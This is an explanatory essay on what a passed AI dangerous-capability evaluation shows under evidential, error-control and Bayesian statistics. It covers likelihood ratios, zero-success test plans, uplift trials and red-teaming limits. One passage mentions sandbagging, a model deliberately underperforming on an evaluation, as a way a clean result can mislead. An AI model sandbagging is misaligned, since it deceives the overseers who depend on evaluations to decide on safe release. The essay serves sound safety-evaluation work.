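# What a passed dangerous-capability evaluation shows under evidential, error-control and Bayesian statistics

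## What it means to pass a dangerous-capability evaluation

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, or help someone do, a specified and seriously harmful task, such as making a dangerous virus or breaking into a well-defended computer network. Developers run these tests before they release a model. The model passes when the outcome meets the evaluator's rule for "threshold not crossed". The simplest pass is a clean result, in which no trial shows the capability.

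Deciding what to conclude from a pass is a problem of statistical inference, and statisticians have disagreed about such problems for roughly a century. The three relevant schools are the evidential (or likelihood), error-control and Bayesian schools. Their members agree on the arithmetic of a clean result but disagree about what to infer from it.

Most dangerous-capability evaluations concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, or autonomous AI research, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an overview from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, considers a capability dangerous only when it weakens a real obstacle on a credible path to harm. For example, a very good explanation of uranium enrichment does not give the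 reader the centrifuges needed to do it. Evaluators therefore begin with a threat model, which describes who might do the harm, what that person can already do and which step stands in the way. They then build their tests around that step.

### Forms of evaluation

Automated tasks are the quickest form of evaluation to run. The evaluator gives the model a fixed set of questions or problems and a program scores the answers, so hundreds of attempts take little time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test of its model Astra on 20 recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The test measured how often the model could turn the flaws into working attacks. Such tasks are often only indirectly linked to real harm. For example, many cyber evaluations use "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a practice system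 and retrieve hidden text. These exercises cover only part of what a real attack involves.

In expert red teaming, specialists play the attacker and adjust their approach to whatever the model does. They can find weaknesses that a fixed list of questions would miss, but when they find nothing, the result is hard to interpret. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warns that finding no risks does not imply that the risks are low, because the outcome depends on who is on the team, how many rounds of attack they get and which tools the model can use. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) adds that red teams usually stop once the model produces harmful content, and rarely check what the same person could have done with a search engine.

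Uplift trials make that comparison by giving one group of people the model and another group only ordinary resources, then measuring how each performs. Vaccaro and colleagues divide performance with the model by performance without it, so a ratio of 1 means the model added nothing. They also recommend testing the model alone, to distinguish people who collaborate with the model from people who just copy its answer.

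*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind, in which 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, spent eight weeks in a real laboratory on tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people who had AI models completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on computer-based tasks instead. Those with AI models had 4.16 times the odds of a correct answer, and their accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. The two findings are compatible, because answering correctly on a computer is very different from growing living cells in a laboratory, but a developer who relied on only one of them could reach a different verdict depending on which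 it chose.

The laboratory trial also illustrates why a pass can be inconclusive. Some people succeed without any model, so the evaluator has to compare groups with and without one, and the trial had so few successes that it could have missed a large difference. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result does not rule out that the model more than doubles a novice's chances. This is one reason the Frontier Model Forum advises caution with negative results.

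### Thresholds and gates

A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer has promised to take some action. Bengio and colleagues describe these promises as if-then commitments. For example, if a model can meaningfully help novices make and use a weapon of mass destruction, the developer will add stronger security, limits on use and real-time monitoring. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks containing such commitments in 2025. OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented new pathways. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that has reached High until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks.

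A deployment gate is the point at which test results determine whether a developer releases a model, and with what safeguards. Developers often start with tests that need few resources. In the sequence that the Frontier Model Forum outlines, a developer may first compare the new model with an older one that it has already judged safe, and stop there if the new model is plainly weaker. If the comparison is inconclusive, the developer tests for a particular skill that experts regard as a bottleneck, and if the model has that skill, the developer simulates a larger part of the threat from end to end. Real assessments are less orderly, and developers often run several kinds of test at once. People then weigh the results. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

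Astra did not pass, because OpenAI concluded that it met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections. It then judged the remaining risk low enough for release, but at first it gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber functions. A developer benefits from a pass, which in this case would have spared OpenAI the extra safeguards required at the Critical level.

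### The simplest statistical model

Suppose an evaluator runs *n* independent trials of one dangerous task and counts *k* successes. The success rate, *p*, is the probability that the model succeeds on a single trial. The danger threshold, *p*₀, is the success rate at or above which the evaluator treats the model as having the capability. Many written thresholds, including OpenAI's, contain no such number, and the Frontier Model Forum considers judging real danger from test scores one of the hardest parts of the work.

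The success rate depends on the test as well as the model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that changing the scoring rule or the elicitation (the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing budget that testers use to bring out a model's best performance) will change the same model's rate. The evaluator also has to decide what counts as one trial. On Kaur's account, an expert who sends a hundred probes, choosing each in light of the last reply, has run only one trial. A second trial requires restarting the whole campaign with no information carried over.

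Each trial fails with probability 1 − *p*, and the probabilities of independent events multiply, so the probability of a clean result is

P(*k* = 0) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Take a model that has failed in all of 300 trials, with a danger threshold of 1%. If its true success rate were exactly 1%, the evaluator would expect three successes on average, and the chance of seeing none is 0.99³⁰⁰, which is 0.049 or 4.9%. About one time in twenty, then, a model that sits exactly at the threshold would come out clean. That would be a false pass, the passing of a model that has the dangerous capability. Kaur gives 299 as the smallest number of trials that keeps this chance below 5% at a rate of 1%. Other success rates give very different chances:

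| True success rate | Expected successes in 300 trials | Probability of a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 9 | 0.01% |
| 2% | 6 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 3 | 4.9% |
| 0.5% | 1.5 | 22% |
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 0.01% | 0.03 | 97% |

These figures assume that the trials are independent, so the outcome of one does not change the chances in the next. They also assume that the trials represent real use, so the success rate in the test is the rate people would get after release. Finally, they assume that the model is not sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on an evaluation. Any of these assumptions can fail in practice, and a clean result may then mean much less than the formula implies.

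### Absent, rare and safe to release

People cite a pass as evidence for claims of very different strength. The strongest is that the capability is absent, meaning that *p* is zero. No finite run of failures can establish this by counting alone. A model with a success rate of 0.1% would fail every one of 300 trials about three times in four, but its users could expect about ten successes in 10,000 attempts.

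A more modest claim is that the capability is rare, meaning that *p* lies below some stated bound. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons that a complication not yet seen in *n* patients may still occur in the next one. For more than 30 patients, they recommended taking 3/*n* as the approximate upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk. For 300 clean trials, the limit is about 1%. The schools disagree about what the "95%" justifies believing, but all of them can interpret a claim that the rate is low, and trials of this kind bear on it directly.

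The claim that a model is safe to release is different again, because it depends on how many people will try to misuse the model, how much damage a single success would do, what safeguards surround the model and what the same people could do without it. None of this appears in *n* or *k*. A success rate of 0.1% might be tolerable if the harm is a defaced website but intolerable if it is an epidemic. The capability also doesn't have to be absent or rare for a model to be released. Astra had the capability, but OpenAI judged it fit for release because of its safeguards.

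### Royall's three questions, and a fourth

The table above gives the chance of a result when the success rate is known, but an evaluator has the result and wants to learn about the rate. The statistician Richard Royall proposed to clear up much of the disagreement about this step by separating three questions: how to interpret the observations as evidence, what to believe, and how to act. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics and a critic of Royall's approach, describes these questions in *Breaking the (Royall) Law! (of likelihood) (C)*.

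A diagnostic test shows how questions about evidence, belief and action can have different answers. Suppose, for illustration, that the test comes back positive for 95% of people who have a disease and 2% of people who do not, and that one person in a thousand has the disease. A positive result is 47.5 times as probable in a sick person as in a healthy one, so it is strong evidence of disease. Yet among 100,000 people, the test would flag 95 of the 100 who are sick and 1,998 of the 99,900 who are healthy, so a person with a positive result has only a 4.5% chance of being sick. The doctor may reasonably believe that the patient is well and still start treatment, if the treatment is mild and the disease is deadly. Royall insisted on keeping these questions separate. He called it "simply and unequivocally wrong" to take the positive result as evidence *against* disease merely because disease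 remains improbable.

The same separation applies to 300 failed trials. On the evidential reading, the evaluator compares the probability of those failures under two different success rates. On the Bayesian reading, she starts with odds that the model is dangerous and uses the failures to revise them. To decide whether to release the model, she must also weigh the harm of releasing a dangerous model against the loss from holding back a safe one.

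Royall left the question of action to the theory of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who judged a statistical procedure by how rarely it would mislead its users in the long run. Mayo disagrees and holds that error rates bear on evidence too. She repeats an example that the statistician George Barnard used against the likelihood view. Someone turns over the top card of a shuffled deck and finds the ace of diamonds. That card is 52 times as probable from a trick deck made up entirely of aces of diamonds as from a normal deck, and Royall accepted that it supports the trick deck by that factor. But any other card would have supported its own trick deck just as strongly, so anyone who reasons this way will find strong evidence of trickery in every normal deck.

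How often a procedure errs is thus a fourth question, and the error-control school puts it first. Mayo (2015), in *Statistical "reforms" without philosophy are blind*, distinguishes two uses of the answer, which are to keep a procedure reliable over many applications and to judge how well a particular claim has stood up to testing. In the running example, the answer is 4.9%, the probability that the rule "pass any model with no successes in 300 trials" passes a model exactly at the threshold. The evaluator can calculate this before the first trial.

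## The evidential reading of a clean result

Evidentialists interpret 300 failed trials by asking which of two success rates made the clean result more probable, and by what factor. Under their rule, the law of likelihood, an observation is evidence for hypothesis A over hypothesis B exactly when it is more probable under A than under B. The strength of the evidence is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the observation under A divided by its probability under B. The philosopher Ian Hacking named the law in 1965, and the statisticians Royall and A. W. F. Edwards built accounts of inference on it. Hacking and Edwards usually wrote "support" where Royall wrote "evidence", as Vieland notes, but the concept is the same.

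If all *n* trials fail, the likelihood ratio of a success rate *p*₁ over a success rate *p*₂ is

((1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₂))ⁿ.

With 300 trials, this gives the following comparisons:

| Comparison | Likelihood ratio after 300 failures |
|---|---|
| 0 over 1% | 20.4 |
| 0.1% over 1% | 15.1 |
| 0.5% over 1% | 4.5 |
| 0 over 0.01% | 1.03 |
| 1% over 2% | 21 |

The clean result is fairly strong evidence for a rate of zero over a rate of 1%, and for 0.1% over 1%. It is much weaker evidence for 0.5% over 1%, and it barely distinguishes zero from 0.01%. It favours 1% over 2% by 21 to 1, but even that comparison may settle little, because both rates count as dangerous.

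As with the positive diagnostic test, evidence is different from belief. The 300 failures would be certain if *p* = 0, but they alone do not make *p* = 0 likely to be true.

### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

The philosopher Elliott Sober used the law of likelihood to work out when a common objection to clean results, that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, is right. Under this law, failing to find something is evidence that it is absent if the failure is more probable when the thing is absent than when it is present. So whenever finding the thing would be evidence of its presence, not finding it is at least some evidence of its absence, though the two pieces of evidence can have very different strengths.

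Sober's main example was the fossil record. Suppose an intermediate form between two species certainly existed if they share an ancestor, and had a 50% chance of existing if they do not. Suppose any form that existed has a 1% chance of being found as a fossil. Finding the fossil then favours common ancestry by 2 to 1. Not finding it favours separate ancestry, but only by 0.995 to 0.99, or about 1.005 to 1. Biologists can ignore such a small effect, so the slogan is nearly correct in this case.

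The strength of a clean result as evidence depends on how likely the evaluation was to detect the capability. Let *d* be the probability that an evaluation produces at least one success if the model has the capability, and assume that a model without the capability never appears to succeed. A clean result then favours absence by a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − *d*). If a capable model succeeds in 1% of trials, 300 trials give a *d* of about 95% and a ratio of 20.4. If it succeeds in 0.01% of trials, the same number of trials gives a *d* of about 3% and a ratio of 1.03. If *d* is zero, the ratio is 1 and the clean result is not evidence. Sober discussed an example from the astronomer Arthur Eddington, in which a net with wide holes brings up only large fish. The catch is no evidence about whether the lake has small fish, because the net could not have held them.

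### Benchmarks and misleading evidence

A likelihood ratio of 20 falls between the two benchmarks Royall proposed, 8 for fairly strong evidence and 32 for strong evidence. He explained them with two urns, one containing only white balls and the other half white and half black. Someone draws balls from one of the urns, replacing each ball before drawing the next. Three white balls in a row favour the all-white urn by 2³, or 8 to 1, and five in a row favour it by 2⁵, or 32 to 1.

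On this scale, the running example gives between fairly strong and strong evidence for a rate of zero over a rate of 1%. A run of 207 failures would have given a likelihood ratio of 8, and a run of 345 would have given 32. To reach the same ratios for 0.5% over 1%, the evaluator would need 413 and 688 failures.

Royall also argued, in *Statistical Evidence* (1997), that his approach limits how often the evidence misleads. If hypothesis B is true, the probability of a likelihood ratio of *k* or more in favour of a rival A is at most 1/*k*. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026) explain why in *E-values as statistical evidence*. When B is true, the average value of the ratio is the sum of each outcome's ratio multiplied by its probability under B. The probabilities under B cancel, leaving the sum of the probabilities under A, which is 1. A quantity that is never negative and averages 1 has at most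 a 1/*k* probability of reaching *k*.

In the running example, a model with a success rate of exactly 1% has a 4.9% chance of a clean result, which would be evidence of 20.4 to 1 for the false hypothesis *p* = 0. That probability equals the bound of 1/20.4. The bound is often less tight. When a clean result gives misleading evidence of 4.5 to 1 for a success rate of 0.5% over the true rate of 1%, the bound is 22%, but the actual probability is still 4.9%.

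### Kaur's evidential ceiling

In July 2026, Kaur used the likelihood ratio to calculate what a clean result can establish on a given testing budget. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security vendor that may benefit from the conclusion that skilled testing is worth more than a fixed list of prompts. But Kaur claims no mathematical novelty, and anyone can check the formulas with a calculator.

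Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result could move the odds between "elevated risk" and "acceptable risk" within the budget. For results that point towards safety, a clean result sets the ceiling, because no other outcome favours the lower rate so strongly. The comparison is between a harm rate *p* and some fraction *r* of it, usually half, since Kaur finds that safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is

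Λ₀ = ((1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*))ⁿ.

The higher rate is on top here, so a smaller number is better evidence of safety. With 300 trials, a rate of 1% and *r* of one half, Λ₀ is 0.22, which is the 4.5 to 1 in the table above turned upside down. When *p* is small, the logarithm of Λ₀ is close to −*np*(1 − *r*), so a tenfold rarer harm needs about ten times as many trials for the same strength of evidence. Kaur calculates how many clean trials are needed to favour half the rate over the full rate:

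| Strength of evidence | Rate of 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| 10 to 1 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| 100 to 1 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

If the evaluator can afford at most *N* trials and wants evidence of strength *k*, the lowest rate at which a clean result can be strong enough is roughly

*p*min = ln *k* / (*N*(1 − *r*)).

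For 100,000 trials and a modest *k* of 2, this boundary is a success rate of about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000 attempts. Kaur concludes that below this rate the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. Kaur does not claim that any particular weapons category falls below the boundary, because nobody has measured the relevant rates well. The strength of evidence a developer should demand depends on the prior odds and the consequences of error.

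The choice of *r* affects these numbers, but not enough to make a small benchmark adequate. Telling 1% from 0.1% at 10 to 1 takes 255 clean trials, compared with 458 for telling 1% from 0.5%. Even comparing against a rate of zero, the easiest case, only halves the boundary. A more sensitive way of scoring answers could help more, because it would record successes from a dangerous model more often.

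#### One success against none

Kaur also asks how the evidence from a clean result compares with the evidence from a single success. One success in *n* trials has the likelihood ratio

Λ₁ = (1/*r*) × ((1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*))ⁿ⁻¹.

One success is 1/*r* times as probable at the higher rate as at the lower, while the *n* − 1 failures favour the lower rate. When the harm is very rare, those failures barely change the likelihood ratio, so with *r* at one half the result favours the higher rate by nearly 2 to 1. A clean result would have a ratio close to 1. With the same *r*, 520 prompts and a higher rate of 0.01%, one success carries about 26 times as much evidence as a clean result, measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio.

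A clean result and one observed harm carry equal evidence at a rate of roughly ln(1/*r*) / (2*n*(1 − *r*)), which is 0.13% for 520 prompts and 0.23% for 300. Above this rate the clean result carries more. Kaur gives the example of a 1% rate and 520 prompts, where a clean result has 1.4 times the evidence of one observed harm. At more than twice the equal-evidence rate, as in this example, one observed harm also favours the lower of the two rates being compared, because several harms would be expected at the higher one. Both results therefore point the same way, though the comparison is easy to misread as a clean result outweighing a failure of safety.

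The running example shows the same effect. An evaluator would expect three successes at a rate of 1% and one and a half at 0.5%, so a single success favours 0.5% over 1% by about 2.3 to 1. But if that success is genuine, it rules out *p* = 0. The result should slightly reassure an evaluator who wanted to know whether the rate was as high as 1%, but not one who hoped the capability was absent. Kaur considers whether a model can produce the harm at all, and gives a reproduced success a likelihood ratio of 1/ε on that question, where ε is the probability of a false finding. If ε were 1%, the ratio would be 100 to 1, however many other trials failed.

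#### Discrimination and attack success

The same formulas apply to expert attacks, with two probabilities in place of the harm rates. Let *q*₁ be the probability that one attack campaign succeeds against a dangerous model, and *q*₀ the probability that it appears to succeed against an acceptable one, perhaps because the scoring is too loose. A failed campaign then favours the hypothesis that the model is acceptable by a likelihood ratio of (1 − *q*₀)/(1 − *q*₁).

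With *q*₁ at 90% and *q*₀ at 10%, one failed campaign gives a likelihood ratio of 9 to 1. A fixed benchmark that compares rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match it. If *q*₀ rises to 85%, even five failed campaigns give only 7.6 to 1. If both probabilities are 90%, failure gives no evidence because it is equally likely with either model. An attack success rate gives only *q*₁, so it can't distinguish these cases. Kaur's figures are illustrative. Measuring *q*₁ requires a positive control, a model known to have the capability, and estimating *q*₀ is even harder.

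#### Eight test suites

Kaur then calculated what a clean result on each of eight widely used test suites, which had between 250 and 2,100 items, could establish for an assumed harm rate. If a model's harm rate is 1%, a suite needs 299 items to keep the chance of a clean result below 5%, and seven of the eight had at least that many. At a harm rate of 0.1%, a suite would need about 2,995 items, more than any of them had. A model with that lower rate would have a 59% chance of a clean result on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and a 73% chance on the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT.

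The suites did worse at comparing models. When one model had a harm rate of 1% and another had half that rate, the suites' chances of detecting the difference ranged from 15% to 59%. An 80% chance would require about 3,679 prompts for each model.

These figures cover only sample size, not the quality of the questions. The suites also measure different things. XSTest checks whether models refuse harmless requests, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. AdvBench mainly tests whether a model complies with harmful requests, so a model that could do serious damage might pass by refusing. The audit is therefore better evidence about the size of current benchmarks than about dangerous-capability evaluations.

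### Hypotheses that cover a range

If the danger threshold is 1%, the hypothesis that a model is dangerous includes every success rate of 1% or higher, so it doesn't give the clean result a single probability. The law of likelihood can't be applied directly to this hypothesis because it requires such a probability.

Royall accepted this limit. In an example that Mayo discusses in *Tour II Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* (2019), 9 of 17 trials of a new medical treatment succeed, and researchers want to know if its success rate exceeds the old treatment's 20%. Most statisticians would read the data as strong evidence that it does. But "above 20%" includes 90%, and the data are 22 times more probable at 20% than at 90%. Royall concluded that, under the law of likelihood, researchers cannot call the data strong evidence that the rate is above 20%. Mayo finds this standard odd,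 since a researcher who infers that the rate is above 20% is not claiming that it is 90%.

Much of the difficulty disappears when there are no successes. The probability of a clean result, (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, falls as *p* rises, so it is at most 4.9% for any rate in the dangerous range, 1% or above. A clean result is therefore at least 20 times as probable under *p* = 0 as under any of those rates. The same bound holds for any weighted average of the probabilities across that range, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose the weights for this comparison.

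Chugg and colleagues offer a more general way to treat a range, the e-value. This is a non-negative number, calculated from the data, that averages at most 1 whichever member of the hypothesis is true. It can be read as the winnings from a bet. For example, an evaluator might stake $1 against the claim that *p* is at least 1%, and receive $20.40 if all 300 trials fail and nothing otherwise. If the claim is true, she at best breaks even on average. A payout of $20.40 is then evidence against the whole dangerous range, because a separate bet of this kind against any single rate in the range would have paid at least as much.

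The safe range is harder to assess because it includes rates such as 0.99%, which is only 1.03 times better supported than 1%. Every rate below 1% is better supported than every rate at or above it, so the evidence favors the safe range, but giving a single figure for its strength requires weighting the rates within each range. If the evaluator spreads the weight evenly from 0 to 1% on the safe side and from 1% to 100% on the dangerous side, the ratio is about 1,900 to 1. If she spreads the dangerous side's weight only from 1% to 2%, the ratio falls to about 21 to 1, even though the trials are the same. Evidentialists try to avoid such weights, which work much like a Bayesian's prior probabilities.

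### Objections to the law of likelihood

Mayo's broadest complaint is that people ask a question they cannot answer with comparisons. An evaluator wants to know whether 300 failures are good evidence that the model is below the threshold, but the law only compares one rate with another. Royall accepted this limit and held that observations "have no valid interpretation as evidence in relation to the single hypothesis". Mayo points out in *Breaking the (Royall) Law!* that the result therefore depends heavily on the choice of rival. An evaluator who compares zero with 3% instead of 1% can report evidence of 9,300 to 1 from the same trials. A developer can prevent this by fixing the danger threshold as the rival before testing begins.

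E-values are a partial reply, because they can measure evidence against one hypothesis without a serious alternative. Chugg and colleagues give the example of a file-compression program that shortens the output of a random number generator. This is evidence that the output isn't random, although nobody believes that the generator works the way the program encodes its files. An evaluator betting against "*p* is at least 1%" can likewise use *p* = 0 as a tool without believing that the capability is absent. Evans (2024), in *The Concept of Statistical Evidence*, objects to e-values as a measure of evidence because users must choose an arbitrary cut-off for rejecting the hypothesis, and because e-values don't show when the data favour it.

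Another objection is that a false hypothesis can often be the best supported. Mayo notes that in repeated trials with a constant success rate, the best-supported rate is always the observed frequency. After a clean result that frequency is zero, so *p* = 0 is the best-supported rate whether there were 300 trials or one. If the true rate were 0.01%, *p* = 0 would still be the best-supported rate in 97% of evaluations with 300 trials.

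Hacking came to reject his own law partly because of a similar case. Suppose an army numbers its tanks from 1 and its enemy captures one with the number 2176. Under the law, the best-supported estimate of the total is 2,176, since any larger total makes that number less probable. An evidentialist can answer that the law only ranks the candidates and doesn't estimate the total. A total of 2,176 is better supported than 3,000 by only 1.4 to 1. After one failed trial, *p* = 0 is better supported than 1% by only 1.01 to 1, which is clearly no reason to release a model. This reply works well as long as people report the ratio and not just the best-supported value.

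Mayo's more serious charge is that the law allows people to choose a hypothesis after seeing the data. Barnard had complained that there is always a better-supported rival, "that things just had to turn out the way they actually did". The trick deck was one such rival. Mayo also cites the statistician Allan Birnbaum's example of an experiment that produces a number from 1 to 100. Under one hypothesis, all the numbers are equally probable. Each of a hundred other hypotheses makes a different number certain. Even if the first hypothesis is true, any number that appears will favour one of the others over it by 100 to 1. The bound of 1/*k* doesn't apply here, because it holds only for a pair of hypotheses chosen in advance.

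In a comment on Mayo's *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014), Michael Lew replied that the law applies only to hypotheses within the same statistical model. The hypothesis that each trial had to end as it did gives every trial its own success rate, so it does not belong to a model with one constant rate. Lew took up the same problem in *The likelihood principle does not entail a ‘sure thing’, ‘evil demon’* (2015). The philosopher Greg Gandenberger asked what stops anyone from enlarging the model to include both hypotheses.

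Lew's restriction makes no difference for a clean result, because the hypothesis that every trial had to fail is *p* = 0, which is already in the model. But Mayo's charge is weaker here than in the card example, because *p* = 0 is the claim that the capability is absent, and an evaluator can name that hypothesis before the first trial. If she also names 1% as its rival, the 1/*k* bound applies. When the true rate is 1%, she will then get evidence this strong against it at most 4.9% of the time.

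Royall's defence was that people who find a trick deck incredible are reporting their prior beliefs, which the evidence was too weak to overcome. Mayo answers that a believable hypothesis may still have been poorly tested. Two developers might both claim that their model's success rate is below 0.1%, but one stated the claim in advance and the other searched many results for a claim that fitted. If the relevant data match, so do the likelihood ratios, and the prior belief in the claim may also be the same. Mayo wants an account of evidence that distinguishes these cases by how capable each procedure was of exposing an error. The dispute also covers whether it matters when an evaluator decides to stop testing.

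Gandenberger thinks that strong intuitions about evidence lead to the law of likelihood, but he concedes that likelihoods alone cannot tell anyone what to believe. He sees adding prior probabilities as one solution. Mayo prefers the remedy that Neyman and Pearson gave in 1930. They argued that to know whether a likelihood ratio is large, one must know how often ratios of that size appear when the hypothesis under test is true.

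## The error-control reading of a clean result

The error-control school took shape in Neyman and Pearson's *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), three years after their remark about likelihood ratios. They doubted that any test based on probability could by itself give valuable evidence for or against a particular hypothesis. They looked instead for rules of behaviour whose users would not go wrong too often "in the long run of experience". One such rule is to calculate a number from the data, reject the hypothesis if the number exceeds a fixed limit, and otherwise accept it. The rule does not show whether the hypothesis is true in any one case, but it is often possible to prove that people who follow it will reject a true hypothesis at most, say, once in a hundred times.

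Mayo (1992) describes a test of whether a coin is fair, in which the tester divides the possible numbers of heads into those that lead her to accept that the coin is fair and those that lead her to reject it. A deployment gate divides the possible results in the same way. In 300 trials of a dangerous task, a model can succeed anywhere from 0 to 300 times, and the gate in the running example passes it only if it never succeeds. Once the evaluator has set this rule, she can calculate how often the gate would pass a model with any given success rate.

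The gate can err by passing a dangerous model or by failing a safe one. Neyman and Pearson compared the choice between two such kinds of error to Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes a conviction should require. Whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or to acquit a guilty one depends on the punishment and on how dangerous released criminals are. Mathematics can show how to control the two errors, but Neyman and Pearson left the investigator to decide how to balance them.

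### Danger as the null hypothesis

Neyman (1977) explained in *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics* that the tester first decides which of the two errors is more important to avoid and keeps its probability at or below a chosen level, α. Among the tests that meet this limit, she then looks for the one that makes the other error least probable. The null hypothesis is the hypothesis she would wrongly reject if she made the more important error.

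People with different interests can therefore choose different null hypotheses for the same experiment. Neyman's example was testing on mice whether a chemical for food or cosmetics causes cancer. The manufacturer may most want to avoid condemning a harmless product, and so take "the chemical is not carcinogenic" as the null hypothesis. Neyman thought the null hypothesis for the person who will eat the chemical or put it on her skin was "unambiguously" that it is carcinogenic, and that she would want a very small probability of wrongly rejecting it.

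The people a dangerous AI model could harm are in the same position as Neyman's consumer. A gate that protects them has "the model is dangerous", or *p* ≥ *p*₀, as its null hypothesis, and the model passes only if the data reject that hypothesis. This design keeps false passes rare.

With the manufacturer's choice, a developer would presume that the model is safe and release it unless the trials showed that it was dangerous. A clean result can never count against that presumption, however few trials there were. If the evaluation had only 10 trials, a model with a success rate of 1% would pass 90% of the time, and the developer could raise that chance by running fewer trials. When danger is the null hypothesis, no model can pass a short evaluation. Even 298 clean trials are too few for a 1% threshold and an α of 5%, because a model at the threshold would produce them 5.004% of the time.

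However, choosing a hypothesis as the null gives no reason to believe it. Dale (2023), in *Confirming the Null*, criticises textbooks that compare the null hypothesis to a defendant presumed innocent. A court must convict or acquit, but a scientist can remain undecided. After 50 clean trials, an evaluator using an α of 5% cannot reject any success rate up to 5.8%. Some of those rates are safe and some are dangerous, so Dale would call the result inconclusive. The model should still not pass the gate, but the developer has not discovered a dangerous capability.

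### How many clean trials a pass requires

The null hypothesis covers every success rate from *p*₀ upwards, but a model exactly at *p*₀ has the best chance of a clean result. An evaluator who limits false passes there therefore limits them for every more dangerous model too. She needs enough trials that

(1 − *p*₀)ⁿ ≤ α.

Taking logarithms of both sides, and reversing the inequality because the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, gives

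*n* ≥ ln α / ln(1 − *p*₀).

The smallest whole numbers that satisfy this are the zero-success plans:

| Largest acceptable chance of a false pass | Threshold of 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 230 | 2,302 | 23,025 |
| 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| 1% | 459 | 4,603 | 46,050 |
| 0.1% | 688 | 6,905 | 69,075 |

As Kaur found for likelihood ratios, a threshold ten times lower requires about ten times as many trials. But reducing the chance of a false pass from one in twenty to one in a thousand requires only 2.3 times as many, because the number of trials depends on the logarithm of that chance, α.

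These error rates hold only if the evaluator follows the plan and reports the result whatever it is. In *‘Low power’ and an all too standard error* (2026), Mayo points out that a test's original error probabilities no longer apply when people report only the results that reach significance. Suppose a developer repeats the 300-trial evaluation on a model with a 1% success rate and reports only the first clean run. Each run has a 4.9% chance of being clean, but the chance of at least one clean run is 22% after five runs and just over 50% after fourteen.

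People can also depart from a plan without meaning to deceive anyone. Neyman described Whitetop, a five-year American cloud-seeding experiment that was supposed to choose the days for seeding at random. His group found that the seeded days had been drier than the others even before seeding began, and in places up to 180 miles away. He concluded that the randomisation had gone wrong, and wondered whether crews had abandoned flights when early reports warned of storms. Evaluators can make a similar mistake if they discard trials that crash or time out, since the model may have been making progress in those trials.

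### Power, and evaluations that were too small

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a 2026 paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi at the machine-learning conference ICML, applies this kind of test to AI. They argue that evaluators readily produce evidence that a model can do something but rarely produce rigorous evidence that it cannot. They frame the negative claim as a one-sided test, asking when *k* successes in *n* independent trials allow an evaluator to conclude that the true success rate is below a threshold *p*₀. "Absent" in their title means "rarer than the threshold", which is the more modest of the claims people make from a clean result.

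Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive exact tests, power curves, a sequential procedure and corrections for testing several capabilities at once. The power of a test is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when that hypothesis is false. For a gate, this is the probability that a model below the threshold passes. A power curve shows how this probability changes with the model's true success rate. With 300 trials and no successes allowed, the power falls from 97% for a model with a rate of 0.01% to 22% at 0.5%. A model needs a rate of about 0.07% or lower, roughly a thirteenth of the threshold, to have at least an 80% chance of passing.

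Close to the threshold, the power is hardly greater than α. A model with a rate of 0.99% is technically safe, but it passes only 5.1% of the time, compared with 4.9% for a model at 1%. The Bayesian statistician Christian Robert (2011), in *Error and Inference*, notes that when two hypotheses border each other, no test can usually accept one when it is true and usually reject it when it is only slightly false. He complains that defenders of error-control tests pass over this problem. An evaluator cannot remove it by choosing a different null hypothesis, but her choice determines which models near the threshold are usually misclassified. If the null hypothesis is that the model is dangerous, safe models near the threshold will usually fail.

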